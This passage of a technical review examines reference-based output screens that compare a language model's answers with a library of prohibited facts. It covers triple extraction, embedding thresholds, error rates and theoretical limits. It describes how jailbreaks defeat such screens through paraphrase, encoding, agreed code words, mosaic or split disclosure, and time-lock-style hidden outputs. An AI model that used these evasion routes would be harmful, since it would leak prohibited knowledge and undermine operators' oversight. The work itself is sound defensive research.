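# Reference-based output screening against jailbreaks that rephrase prohibited knowledge

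## How the screen works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. They learn some material that their developers do not want them to reveal, such as private data, copyrighted passages, trade secrets and instructions for making weapons. Developers train the models to refuse requests for this material. A jailbreak is an input or conversation designed to make a model answer anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as "a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs".

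A reference-based output screen is a filter between the model and the user. Its operator stores prohibited facts, passages or sample answers in a reference library. The screen compares each answer with the library before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if its content is close enough to an entry. The comparison is meant to work on meaning rather than wording, because a jailbroken model will rarely state a prohibited fact in the operator's words. How well such a screen handles facts that are rephrased, disguised or split into parts is still a fairly open empirical question.

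Filtering the prompts alone leaves a gap, since a request is easy to disguise. NIST lists encodings, character substitutions, swapped words, translation into less common languages and gradual multi-turn approaches among the known techniques. Several of them share a mechanism: the altered request falls outside the examples on which the developer trained the model to refuse, yet the model can still make sense of it. A prompt filter runs into the same trouble, and it also has to predict what the model will answer. An output filter has nothing to predict. Whatever the prompt looked like, the answer must carry the prohibited knowledge in a form that the attacker can use, which gives the defender something comparatively fixed to look for. (Only comparatively: someone who can disguise a request can also ask for a disguised answer.)

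The screen would normally be one layer of defence among several. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safety training, then filters at deployment, then monitoring afterwards as layers that may each catch what the others miss. It also cites research in which attacks designed to defeat each layer got past several of them.

Developers also use keyword lists, trained classifiers and unlearning to keep models from revealing prohibited knowledge. A keyword list blocks any answer that contains a listed string, but misses answers that convey the same fact in other words. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), for example, models told to keep a secret word out of their stories never wrote it, but one whose secret was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument of warm amber wood. Trained classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, decide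 from patterns they learned on labelled examples, without looking anything up. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes using language models as judges or classifiers as the dominant approach, though it requires a full model run for every request. Unlearning changes the model itself so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data, which *GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the forget set. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid unlearning.

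A reference library is easier to maintain than these alternatives because an operator can add or delete an entry in a minute without retraining anything. The drawback is that someone has to write the prohibited facts down in one place, and a good list of them is itself dangerous.

### From an answer to a distance

The fullest version of the screen checks each fact separately. It splits the answer into claims, turns each claim into a subject-relation-object triple, converts the triple into numbers, finds the nearest entry in the reference library and compares the distance with a threshold. If this comparison flags a claim, the screen blocks the answer, removes the offending part or passes the case to a person.

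A search of the literature found no published test of this complete design under jailbreak attack, though its parts exist separately. *KG-DF* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches a stored collection of triples by embedding, but it uses keywords from the user's prompt rather than claims from the answer. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) checks answers against a library, but it compares whole responses. The clearest descriptions of the individual steps come mostly from work on other kinds of systems.

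A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object. *ThinkEval* (2025), a study of what leaks from a model after someone has edited a fact out of it, shows how to extract triples from prose. The method splits a model's answer into separate statements, and a language model then turns each statement into triples such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts). Human experts remove incorrect triples and add missing ones. A live screen has no experts to make these corrections and has perhaps a second or two to work.

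*SocraticKG* (2026), a method for building knowledge graphs (large networks of triples), requires each triple to hold a single fact, name its subject and object with specific noun phrases, and express the relation as a short verb phrase. It discards any triple with an ambiguous pronoun and skips any claim whose relation is unclear. This is reasonable for a knowledge graph, where a missing fact does little harm. A screen would leave every discarded claim unchecked, so the software would have to work out what "it" refers to instead of discarding the sentence.

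Next comes the embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The list usually runs to hundreds of numbers or more, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, called cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus that. For a triple $t$ from the answer and a triple $r$ from the library, with $e(\cdot)$ for the embedding,

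$$d(t, r) = 1 - \frac{e(t)\cdot e(r)}{\lVert e(t)\rVert \, \lVert e(r)\rVert}.$$

Suppose the answer yields triples $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the library holds $r_1, \dots, r_m$. The screen blocks the answer exactly when

$$\min_{1 \le i \le n,\; 1 \le j \le m} d(t_i, r_j) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the distance threshold, the distance below which a pair counts as a match.

Computer security has long relied on blocklists, against spam and malicious domains among other things, and some of them already work by similarity. Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter (2026), in *Half-Moon Cookie*, write down essentially the same rule for malware: a program counts as blocked if its fingerprint lies within a set distance of any fingerprint on the list. (Their own contribution is a way to run the check without showing the list to the person whose file it is, which an operator with a library of dangerous facts might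 well want.)

Because the rule uses the minimum distance between answer triples and library triples, one close pair is enough to block an answer, even if the rest is harmless. A longer answer or a larger library can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a new library entry can add catches or false alarms but cannot remove any. The rule also compares triples only one pair at a time, so it misses a prohibited fact split across two answer triples if each is at a safe distance from the library.

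When the minimum distance falls below the threshold, the operator can log, filter, modify or flag the content, or trigger a human override, all of which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* mentions. Triples make redaction practical because the matching triple identifies a particular sentence to remove, though a visible gap also confirms to an attacker that the model had prohibited information to give. Sending the case to a reviewer makes sense when the distance is close to the threshold.

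The screen also delays the answer. Chat services show text while the model is still writing it, but the screen cannot check a claim until it is finished, so it has to hold the text back by at least a sentence. Deng and colleagues avoid this delay by filtering during generation. Their system drops a possible continuation if its last word reaches a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a forbidden phrase, although one word conveys much less information than a triple.

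### Where to put the threshold

A fixed cut-off for cosine similarity, such as 0.8, stops working when the embedding model changes. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a study of software that reuses stored answers for similar questions, sets its cut-off at 0.55 under the MiniLM model, the typical similarity there between a question and its nearest neighbour. Under another model, gte-base, two questions picked at random have an average similarity of about 0.74, so nearly every pair would count as a match at 0.55. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports the same problem with program code. A similarity of 0.71 already indicates a strong match under the BGE-small model, while E5-small scores most distinct pairs near 0.85 and needs a cut-off of about 0.92.

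The operator has to calibrate the similarity threshold, and one way is to start from unrelated text. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which measures how often a model retells passages from five novels, compared 500 passages from those novels with 500 from five other books. The similarities averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The threshold was set 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.625 (a distance of 0.375), a level that a normal distribution exceeds one time in a thousand. On the calibration data, it caught every true match and flagged at most 0.4% of the rest.

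This result is only partly reassuring for a screen. The 0.4% is an upper limit, but it is four times the calculation's target of one in a thousand. More importantly, the unrelated text came from other books, whereas the harmless answers most likely to trigger a screen cover the same subject as the prohibited ones.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on a public competition in attacking an email assistant, used paraphrases of the text to be blocked to set its thresholds. It gave each blocked sentence its own threshold, rather than using a single global one, because sentences are unevenly spread in embedding space. A language model paraphrased each sentence, and the threshold was set at the largest distance between a paraphrase and the original. In the general version of the method, the operator chooses what share of paraphrases may escape, and a theorem guarantees that limit for new paraphrases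 from the same generator. The guarantee does not hold, as the paper notes, against adaptive attackers or anyone who produces the wording by other means, and these groups include nearly everyone a jailbreak screen is meant to stop.

With either method, the distances of matches and non-matches still overlap. *SPARTA* (2025) used an eight-billion-parameter embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to separate true paraphrases from sentences that had drifted in meaning. The best cosine cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.749. (F1 combines the share of accepted sentences that are true paraphrases with the share of true paraphrases that are accepted; a perfect filter scores 1.) At that cut-off, 67.1% of the accepted sentences were true paraphrases, which implies that the filter found about 85% of the true paraphrases. Sentences that have drifted in meaning are probably a harder test than random text, but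 they are also closer to what a screen would face.

An operator is likely to set a maximum false-alarm rate and accept the resulting catch rate. *SearchInject* (2026) does this for a filter that removes manipulated pages from search results. In the calibration data, the filter caught 80.4% of manipulated results while quarantining at most 0.5% of clean ones. The 0.5% limit is not guaranteed to hold on new pages.

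### An invented glaze recipe

In this invented example, a pottery sells a glaze called Merrow Blue and wants its chatbot to keep the recipe secret. The reference library holds one triple, (Merrow Blue, gets its colour from, crushed mussel shell), and the threshold is a cosine distance of 0.25. The distances in the table are also invented.

| Sentence in the answer | Triple | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
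| "Merrow Blue gets its colour from crushed mussel shell." | (Merrow Blue, gets its colour from, crushed mussel shell) | 0.00 | blocked |
| "To reach that shade, the workshop stirs pulverised mussels' shells into the Merrow glaze." | (Merrow glaze, owes its shade to, pulverised mussels' shells) | 0.19 | blocked |
| "Merrow Blue first went on sale in 1931." | (Merrow Blue, first went on sale in, 1931) | 0.46 | passes |
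| "Merrow Blue does not get its colour from crushed mussel shell." | (Merrow Blue, does not get its colour from, crushed mussel shell) | 0.08 | blocked |

The verbatim leak is easy to catch, even with a keyword list. The screen exists to catch paraphrases. This one falls inside the threshold by a small margin, so a looser rewording might get through. The sentence about 1931 passes because it shares only its subject with the secret. But if the pottery set its threshold at 0.5 for extra safety, its chatbot couldn't discuss the company's history.

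The denial shares nearly all its words with the library entry and lies closer to it, at a distance of 0.08, than the paraphrase does at 0.19. Any threshold low enough to let the denial through therefore also lets the paraphrase through. The extraction step can even reduce the denial's distance to zero, because a language model told to keep relations short may drop the "does not".

A second check could test whether the two statements agree. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, similarly combines methods, on the grounds that no single one covers both verbatim leaks and paraphrases. It uses exact matching for planted markers, pattern matching for formats such as card numbers, and a language model to judge rewordings. A language-model judge requires a model run for each request, which a simple distance check was supposed to avoid.

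It is also unclear whether the screen should pass the denial. Taken literally, the denial gives no secret away, but a rival potter who reads that Merrow Blue contains no mussel shell, whatever people may say, learns that people say it does.

### How the errors add up

Two rates describe a screen's performance. Recall is the share of prohibited answers that it blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted answers that it blocks. Both depend on every step of the pipeline. If, hypothetically, the extraction step captures 95% of prohibited facts and the distance step recognises 95% of those, the screen's recall is about 90%. A better embedding model would not help with facts that the extraction step failed to turn into triples.

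False positives pile up with the length of the answer. Say the screen wrongly matches a harmless triple once in a thousand times, and an answer contains 20 triples whose errors are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them triggers a block is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{20} \approx 0.0198,$$

or about 2%. Real triples from one answer are not independent. They share a subject, so false matches will tend to come in clumps, and for the same rate per triple the share of blocked answers will be somewhat lower than 2%. The clumps fall on the people who ask legitimate questions near a prohibited subject, a ceramics teacher in the pottery's case. To get the rate per answer back down to 0.1%, the operator would need a false match no more than about once in 20,000 triples.

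Prohibited answers are also rare, so even a low false-positive rate can make most blocks wrong. If 10 in a million answers are prohibited, a screen with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per answer correctly blocks 9 answers and wrongly blocks about 1,000, so fewer than one block in a hundred is right. At the 2% rate from the previous calculation, it would wrongly block about 20,000 answers and still correctly block only 9.

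The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a block. Users might hardly notice if one answer in a thousand failed to appear. If a person has to review every block, a company can manage a thousand cases, but at that rate a service that produces a billion answers would generate a million. An operator who treats blocks as evidence of bad intent and suspends accounts because of them would nearly always suspend the wrong person.

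An average recall of 90% also overstates how well the screen holds up against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of slipping through, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. Attackers also do not choose their attempts at random. Zhang and colleagues define their blocklist's detection rate as the chance of catching the bad item it catches least reliably, and an attacker who is free to experiment will push a screen's recall towards that worst case.

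The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the prohibited content, as judged by a stated method. It means little unless the reader knows how the testers attacked. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is developed against that particular defence. Adaptive attacks can succeed often even when static attacks rarely do.

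### Paraphrase, obfuscation and split disclosure

NIST classifies jailbreak techniques by what the attacker does to the prompt, and its "word transformation" category includes both synonym swapping and splitting sensitive words into fragments. For a reference-based screen, it is more useful to classify techniques by which step of the pipeline the altered answer defeats.

A paraphrase restates the same content in other ordinary words. The extraction step still produces a proper triple, with a recognisable subject, relation and object, but the triple's position in embedding space changes. The screen catches it only if its distance from a library entry stays below the threshold. Paraphrase is the one case the operator can prepare for directly, by tuning the threshold or adding rewordings to the library.

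Obfuscation disguises the same content, for example by encoding it, translating it or substituting terms. The screen mostly fails here before it measures any distance. The extraction step may get no triples from an encoded passage, in which case the rule has no distances to take a minimum over and the answer passes. Translation is a milder disguise, because the extractor may still work and an embedding model trained on several languages may put the translated triple near the original. Substituted terms are harder to handle. If the chatbot has agreed to call mussel shell "the grey stuff", the answer contains well-formed triples about grey stuff, and their distance from the library entry is large and, in a sense, correct, because the term's meaning was agreed elsewhere in the conversation. Changing the threshold fixes none of these problems. The operator has to decode or translate the answer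 first, which requires knowing how it was disguised.

Split disclosure spreads the prohibited content over several answers that each look harmless. One answer might mention that Merrow Blue gets its colour from something found on the seashore, and a later one, in a chat about shellfish, that the pottery buys mussel shells by the sack. The screen extracts and embeds the triples correctly and measures their distances accurately, but no single triple is close to the recipe.

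Storing the whole conversation and applying the same rule to it would change nothing, because the smallest distance in the conversation is the smallest of the distances the screen has already computed for each answer. To catch the recipe, the screen would also have to combine triples from different answers into new ones and test those. Ten answers of 20 triples each contain 200 triples, which form 19,900 pairs. If the screen merged every pair and still falsely matched one in a thousand, it would raise about 20 false alarms in an innocent conversation.

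## What theory says about filtering by meaning

A better extractor or embedding model would fix some of the failures described so far. Several theoretical papers claim that others will remain however good the software gets, because they are inherent in judging text by its meaning. Almost all of this work concerns filters that try to recognise harmful text in general, so each result needs checking against the narrower task of comparing an answer with a reference library.

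### Undecidability, reversible disguises and harmless parts

The broadest argument comes from Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Position* that nobody can guarantee a semantic filter will catch all the prohibited content a capable model might write. They call a filter semantic if it judges a text by its meaning, and syntactic if it checks whether a pattern is present, as a keyword list does.

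Part of the case against filtering by meaning comes from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, is undecidable unless the answer is the same for every program. An operator might want to block malicious programs written by a language model, but the theorem implies that no filter can judge every program correctly.

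The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real systems with bounded inputs and outputs. It is even less relevant to a library of facts, because whether Merrow Blue, the invented glaze, gets its colour from mussel shell is not a question about a program's behaviour. The screen's rule always finishes, because it computes a finite number of distances and takes the smallest. In principle the operator could settle every case in advance, since there are finitely many answers of a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and 500 pieces to an answer, though, there are about $10^{2349}$ answers, too many to check in practice. Undecidability is therefore a poor objection to screening for facts, though it has some force if the library holds malicious code, because two programs can do the same thing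 without resembling each other.

Their argument from reversible transformations is much harder to dismiss, and a limit on length does not weaken it. Suppose the user and the model share a code that turns any text into another text and back again. If a plain answer is prohibited, its coded version should be prohibited too, since the user can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a filter that sees only the answer, and has no access to the code, can be consistent only by blocking everything or allowing everything. For any prohibited text and any permitted one, some code swaps the two. The user might have that code, so the permitted text could be the prohibited one in disguise, and a filter that blocks one must block the other.

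Using a finite library doesn't avoid this problem, because the proof works with a single entry. For example, "The workshop opens at nine" could be used as code for the mussel-shell recipe.

But the proof covers every possible code, however far-fetched. Someone would already have to know the recipe to make this particular sentence stand for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would need a general-purpose code that works on text the attacker has never seen. Such codes tend to produce text that looks encoded, and an operator can block whatever the screen cannot read, though this would also block some legitimate uses of encoded text.

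The proof also assumes that the model can carry out any transformation the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues doubted in 2024 that existing models could always do this, but they noted that GPT-4 was already good at encrypting its own output and that a model with a code interpreter, a tool for running programs, meets the assumption. The result covers only filters that check the answer alone, so it would not apply to a screen that also checked the prompt. Such a screen would have to work out what the prompt's instructions do to the text, however, and Rice's theorem implies that this kind of question is hard in general.

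Their remaining argument is about a form of split disclosure they call mosaic prompts. The attacker knows how the parts fit together and asks for each one in a different conversation, from a different account or even from a different company's model, so no filter checks the parts together. Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets a model that follows the attacker's instructions convey one bit per answer. At eight bits a character, a 500-character recipe would take 4,000 answers.

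Asking for a secret in parts works better against some entries in a reference library than others. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, an attacker gains nothing from parts that are too small. A model will supply the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the secret can put them in the right order. A glaze with one secret ingredient has few useful parts to ask for, while a thirty-step manufacturing process has many, most of them probably in textbooks. A library that stores the process as thirty separate triples would either miss the combination or block textbook material.

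### Filters with less computing power than the recipient

The argument from reversible transformations requires a code that the user and the model share and the filter lacks. The results in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) do not require a shared code. In them, the filter fails because it has too little computing time.

Ball and colleagues' results rely on two ideas from cryptography. A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to undo. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a certain huge number. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The puzzle's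 maker knows the huge number's prime factors and can use them to skip to the end. Nobody has proved that such puzzles are as slow to solve as they seem, so Ball and colleagues state their results as conditional on that assumption.

If the puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied stream of harmless prompts there is a model, and a stream of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter can tell the two streams apart if it runs much faster than the model. This is because such a filter lacks the time the model has to solve the puzzle. Real filters are usually weaker than the models they guard. Ball and colleagues give the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots it might be used with.

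This theorem concerns prompts, and if anything it is a reason to filter outputs instead. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters. Starting from any harmless model, they can construct another of similar speed whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's harmless ones. This holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model, provided that detecting the harm requires a calculation too long for the filter to perform. Their everyday example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer. They write that output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise.

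A reference library is meant to make harm easy to recognise. Someone has already judged the facts in it, so the screen only has to look up a plainly stated one, given a good embedding model, which is a large assumption. The output theorem is therefore a problem for the screen mainly when the answer is locked, so that reading it takes a lot of computation. The screen has a second or two for that computation, while the recipient can leave a computer running overnight.

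Both theorems establish only that suitable models exist. Ball and colleagues designed theirs to look for hidden puzzles and open them. The theorems do not show that any commercial chatbot would do the same. They defend this design by arguing that an outside body, such as a regulator, needs a filter that works whatever is inside the model. That seems right for a regulator. A company screening a model it trained has less reason to worry that the model was built to defeat the screen, but it still has to worry about users who teach an ordinary model to hide its answers.

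Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through each of two trained classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, sent the prompts that passed to models fine-tuned to comply, and ran the answers through the same classifier. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and then 59–67% of the resulting answers, or 20–23% of attempts overall. ShieldGemma let through 66–71% overall. Simple encodings raised the share of prompts that Llama Guard let through from 34% to between 66% and 88%. The attacks were static, the classifiers had no reference library, and the rates count every answer that passed, whether or not it contained anything harmful. Small classifiers evidently miss a lot, but time-lock puzzles aren't needed to explain these misses.

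### Harm as what the asker learns

When a mosaic prompt gets the asker the recipe through answers that are each permitted, it is hard to say which answer was the leak. Glukhov and most of the same co-authors returned to this problem in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which locates the harm in what the reader learns rather than in the answer. The paper distinguishes a security adversary, who wants the model to produce a particular prohibited output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to know something and does not care how the model words it.

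They measure the inferential adversary's success by the change in belief. Let $p_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct answer to a prohibited question before the conversation, and $p_{\text{after}}$ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\mathrm{IIL} = p_{\text{after}} \, \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Suppose a rival potter thinks five ingredients are equally likely to colour Merrow Blue, so mussel shell starts with a probability of 20%. Several innocent-looking answers about beaches and shellfish suppliers raise it to 80%. With natural logarithms, the leakage is $0.8 \times \ln 4 \approx 1.11$. If the chatbot had stated the recipe, the leakage would have been $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. The hints leaked more than two-thirds as much as stating the recipe would have, but a screen that found no match in any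 of the answers would have recorded no leak.

Multiplying the logarithm by $p_{\text{after}}$ keeps the measure from exaggerating small shifts. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, but an adversary at 0.9% still knows almost nothing. The weighted leakage is about 0.02 for the first rise and 1.98 for the second.

In theory, the definition also settles how to treat the denial that Merrow Blue contains mussel shell. The denial is harmful to the extent that it makes the rival more confident that Merrow Blue does contain it. That depends on what the rival already believed and how much the rival trusts the chatbot, and no screen can measure either. Leakage is therefore better suited to testing a screen than to running one. A reference library makes the test easy to set up, because the tester can turn each triple into a question by blanking out its object, as in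 "Merrow Blue gets its colour from what?"

Glukhov and colleagues expect output filters to do fairly well against security adversaries. Even a jailbreak that splits up the sensitive words in a prompt, or escalates over many turns, normally ends with the model writing something prohibited, which an output filter can look for. The inferential adversary, however, never needs such an output. In their experiment, harmless-looking sub-questions leaked more information on average than a conventional jailbreak.

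A guarantee against this adversary would have to cap the expected leakage, whatever the adversary believes at the start and whatever it asks. If each answer leaks at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero when the answers are independent given what the adversary already believes. In that case, a cap of 0.1 over ten questions allows 0.01 per answer.

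To show how much such a guarantee might reduce a chatbot's usefulness, Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply. The probability of a real answer is $\epsilon$ divided by the leakage of the worst possible single exchange (or 1, if that is smaller). If the worst exchange reveals the whole recipe, a leakage of 1.61, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the chatbot gives a real answer to about one question in 160. Its usefulness to honest customers falls in the same proportion. Nobody would deploy this. A better mechanism could be more useful, but Glukhov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the usefulness of any mechanism that keeps to the cap. Such a mechanism can be very useful only to people whose questions have little to do with the prohibited one, or when its answers push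 the adversary towards permitted conclusions. The ceramics teacher wants to know roughly what the rival wants to know, and so would get little use from it.

A reference-based screen also differs from their mechanism in what its refusals can reveal. The mechanism's safe replies must leak nothing, which is plausible because it sends them at random. A screen blocks an answer because of its content, so the refusal itself can leak information. If the chatbot talks freely about whether the glaze contains kelp ash or oyster shell but refuses to discuss mussels, a customer can infer that the secret involves mussels. Adding decoy entries for oyster shell and kelp ash would make refusals less revealing but would cause more false positives.

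### How many dimensions a library needs

An embedding has a fixed number of dimensions, and one might suspect that a large enough library won't fit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit of this kind for search engines. They consider $n$ documents and require that for every possible set of $k$ documents there is some query that ranks exactly those $k$ on top, with each of them scoring at least $2\gamma$ above every other document. The number of dimensions $d$ must then satisfy

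$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}.$$

The gap in scores forces the queries for different sets to lie a minimum distance apart. A sphere can hold only a limited number of points with that spacing, and this number grows with the dimension. The number of possible sets grows rapidly with $k$, so the required dimension grows too.

A reference-based screen requires much less, because one close entry is enough to block an answer. So $k$ is 1, and the number of sets equals the number of entries. The table gives the minimum dimension at $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues regard as roughly standard for current models. The column for one entry comes from setting $k = 1$ in their formula, and the other columns are theirs.

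| Entries or documents | One nearest entry | Sets of 2 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 6 | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 17 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions. Retrieving sets of 1,000 entries can require more than that, while finding a single nearest entry requires very few. These figures are lower bounds, and real requirements are higher. When Weller and colleagues let a computer place the points freely, with no language involved, 100 documents in sets of two took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. Multiplying a lower bound of 9 by four or five still gives fewer than 50 dimensions, far below 4,096.

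A lower bound cannot show that a given dimension is enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the dimension needed when one cut-off applies to all queries, as the screen's threshold does. If each query matches at most $k$ documents, $2k+1$ dimensions are always enough for that cut-off to separate matches from non-matches. With one match per query, three dimensions are enough for a library of any size.

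Three dimensions would be useless in practice because the points lie too close to the cut-off. With a million entries, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee in three dimensions is about two parts in ten trillion, so the smallest change of wording would move a text across the cut-off. They also show that the widest possible margin, up to a constant factor, requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(n/k)$. For single matches this is $\log n$, so a library of a million entries needs only about twice as many dimensions as a library of a thousand.

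So there is enough room for the library, and the difficulty is getting the embedding model to put a new text in the right place. Weller and colleagues tested this with LIMIT, a set of very simple sentences about who likes what and questions such as "who likes apples?". Leading embedding models placed fewer than 20% of the right documents among their first 100 results out of 50,000. A smaller version has only 46 documents, which fit into 12 dimensions when the computer places the points freely, but the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the right documents with its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents and questions together, answered every question correctly. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, a standard keyword method lost more than 89% of its score and an embedding model, Qwen3, lost 38.9%. Embeddings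 therefore have a real advantage over keyword lists, but swapping nouns alone still caused a large loss.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two sources of error. On 20 search datasets, they froze the stored document vectors and computed, for each question, a point in the space that would retrieve the right documents. These points retrieved over 95% of the right documents on nearly every dataset, even with a small embedding model. The points where the models themselves placed the questions mostly retrieved less than 50%, and often less than 25%. Extra training fit the models to the training questions but did not generalize. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached 98% on the questions it had trained on and about 25% on new ones.

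Wikum and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning can be intractable. They construct a search task that a small neural network could perform perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance on it. This is another existence proof, and natural language may be easier than the task they construct. The percentages don't carry over to a screen either, because BRIGHT's questions often share few keywords with the documents that answer them, whereas a paraphrase of a library entry at least states the same fact. The diagnosis does carry over. A screen that misses a paraphrase has most likely put it in the wrong place, and adding a few thousand rewordings to the training data may fix little beyond those rewordings.

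### Worst cases and the cost of an attack

The impossibility theorems concern guarantees, which a single successful attack breaks, even if nobody could find that attack in practice. Operators mostly want something weaker, which is to make attacks slow, expensive and unreliable enough that most attackers give up. Virus scanners, for example, are useful even though Rice's theorem rules out a perfect one. The theorems don't measure how much effort an attack takes on average, so companies measure it in other ways, such as by counting the hours that hired attackers need.

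In the position paper, Glukhov and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that attackers may never reliably find the programs that make filtering undecidable, so insisting on a filter that can verify every case may be too conservative. The concession does not cover reversible transformations and mosaic prompts, which they think attackers could use dependably. The remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to find a working disguise or decomposition, and how far it spreads afterwards. Attacks stay difficult on average if each attacker has to invent a new disguise or decomposition for each secret, but the worst case soon becomes common if one person can automate the method and publish it.

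Experiments cannot confirm or refute the theorems. A screen that blocks a thousand attacks might still miss the next one. But the theoretical accounts differ on where a screen should fail, and experiments can test those differences.

If unknown transformations are the main weakness, recall should fall sharply on disguises the operator has not anticipated and recover once the screen has the right decoder. A fair test would also check that the disguised answer is still accurate after decoding, since a garbled recipe is useless. If limited computing power is the cause, a larger comparison model using the same library should miss less, and the misses should keep falling as the screen approaches the size of the model it guards. Misses that persist at equal size would suggest that the screen lacks context, such as a code word agreed earlier in the conversation.

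Some embedding models still work when their vectors are shortened, which allows an even simpler test of whether dimension is the bottleneck. If it were, recall on paraphrases at a fixed false-positive rate would fall steeply with each cut and rise with longer vectors. If the bottleneck is where the model places texts, as Wikum and colleagues found in search, the same rewordings should get past the filter at 1,000 dimensions and at 4,000.

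Inferential leakage could let an attacker learn prohibited knowledge even if a screen blocked every prohibited statement, and the screen's logs would not show it. To check for this, a tester could let an attacking model question the chatbot for ten or twenty turns, count the prohibited statements the screen blocked, and ask the attacker after each turn to fill in the blanked-out triples. Answers that improved from turn to turn would suggest leakage. To separate the effect of hints from prior knowledge, the tester would need to put the same questions to an attacking model that had not questioned the chatbot.

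## How far rewording and disguise move a text from its reference

A screen can miss a prohibited fact even when nobody is trying to evade the screen. The extraction step may fail to turn the fact into a triple, the library may have no entry for it, or the embedding model may place it too far from the entry it should match. Researchers have measured each kind of failure, mostly in systems built for other purposes, such as fact-checking and unlearning. Their results roughly indicate how well the parts work, but not how well a complete screen would work.

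### Facts that never become triples

*SocraticKG*, whose extraction rules skip any unclear claim, also reports how many facts survive extraction. The test used MINE, a benchmark of 100 articles with 15 verified facts each. Each method turned each article into a graph of triples, and a language model judged whether the graph supported each fact. Extracting triples directly from the text kept 66.5% of the facts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 86.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. GraphRAG and KGGen, two other graph-building methods, kept between 44% and 69%. SocraticKG's method first has the model write questions and answers about the text (who, what, when, where, why and how) and then extracts triples from those. It kept 73.4% of the facts with Qwen and 96.3% with Claude.

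Newer models probably miss fewer facts. But a screen has to run its extractor on every answer, so an operator will be tempted to use a small, cheap one. A live chat also leaves little time for an extra round of questions.

The test was also more lenient than a screen would be. For each fact, the judge was given the eight most similar points in the graph and everything within two links of them, so a fact spread over several linked triples still counted as recovered. In one article, the extracted triples linked bees to cross-pollination and cross-pollination to genetic diversity, which together imply that bees promote genetic diversity. A screen whose library holds that fact as one triple compares it with each extracted triple separately, and may match neither.

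*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) indirectly measures how often such chains break. It uses quiz questions that each require several facts and come with passages containing the answer. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted triples from the passages, with up to two further rounds to find any it had missed. The triples formed no unbroken path to the answer for 2.6% to 14.2% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these failures come from the datasets, since a passage can lack a fact that the question needs, so the extractor's own failure rate is lower.

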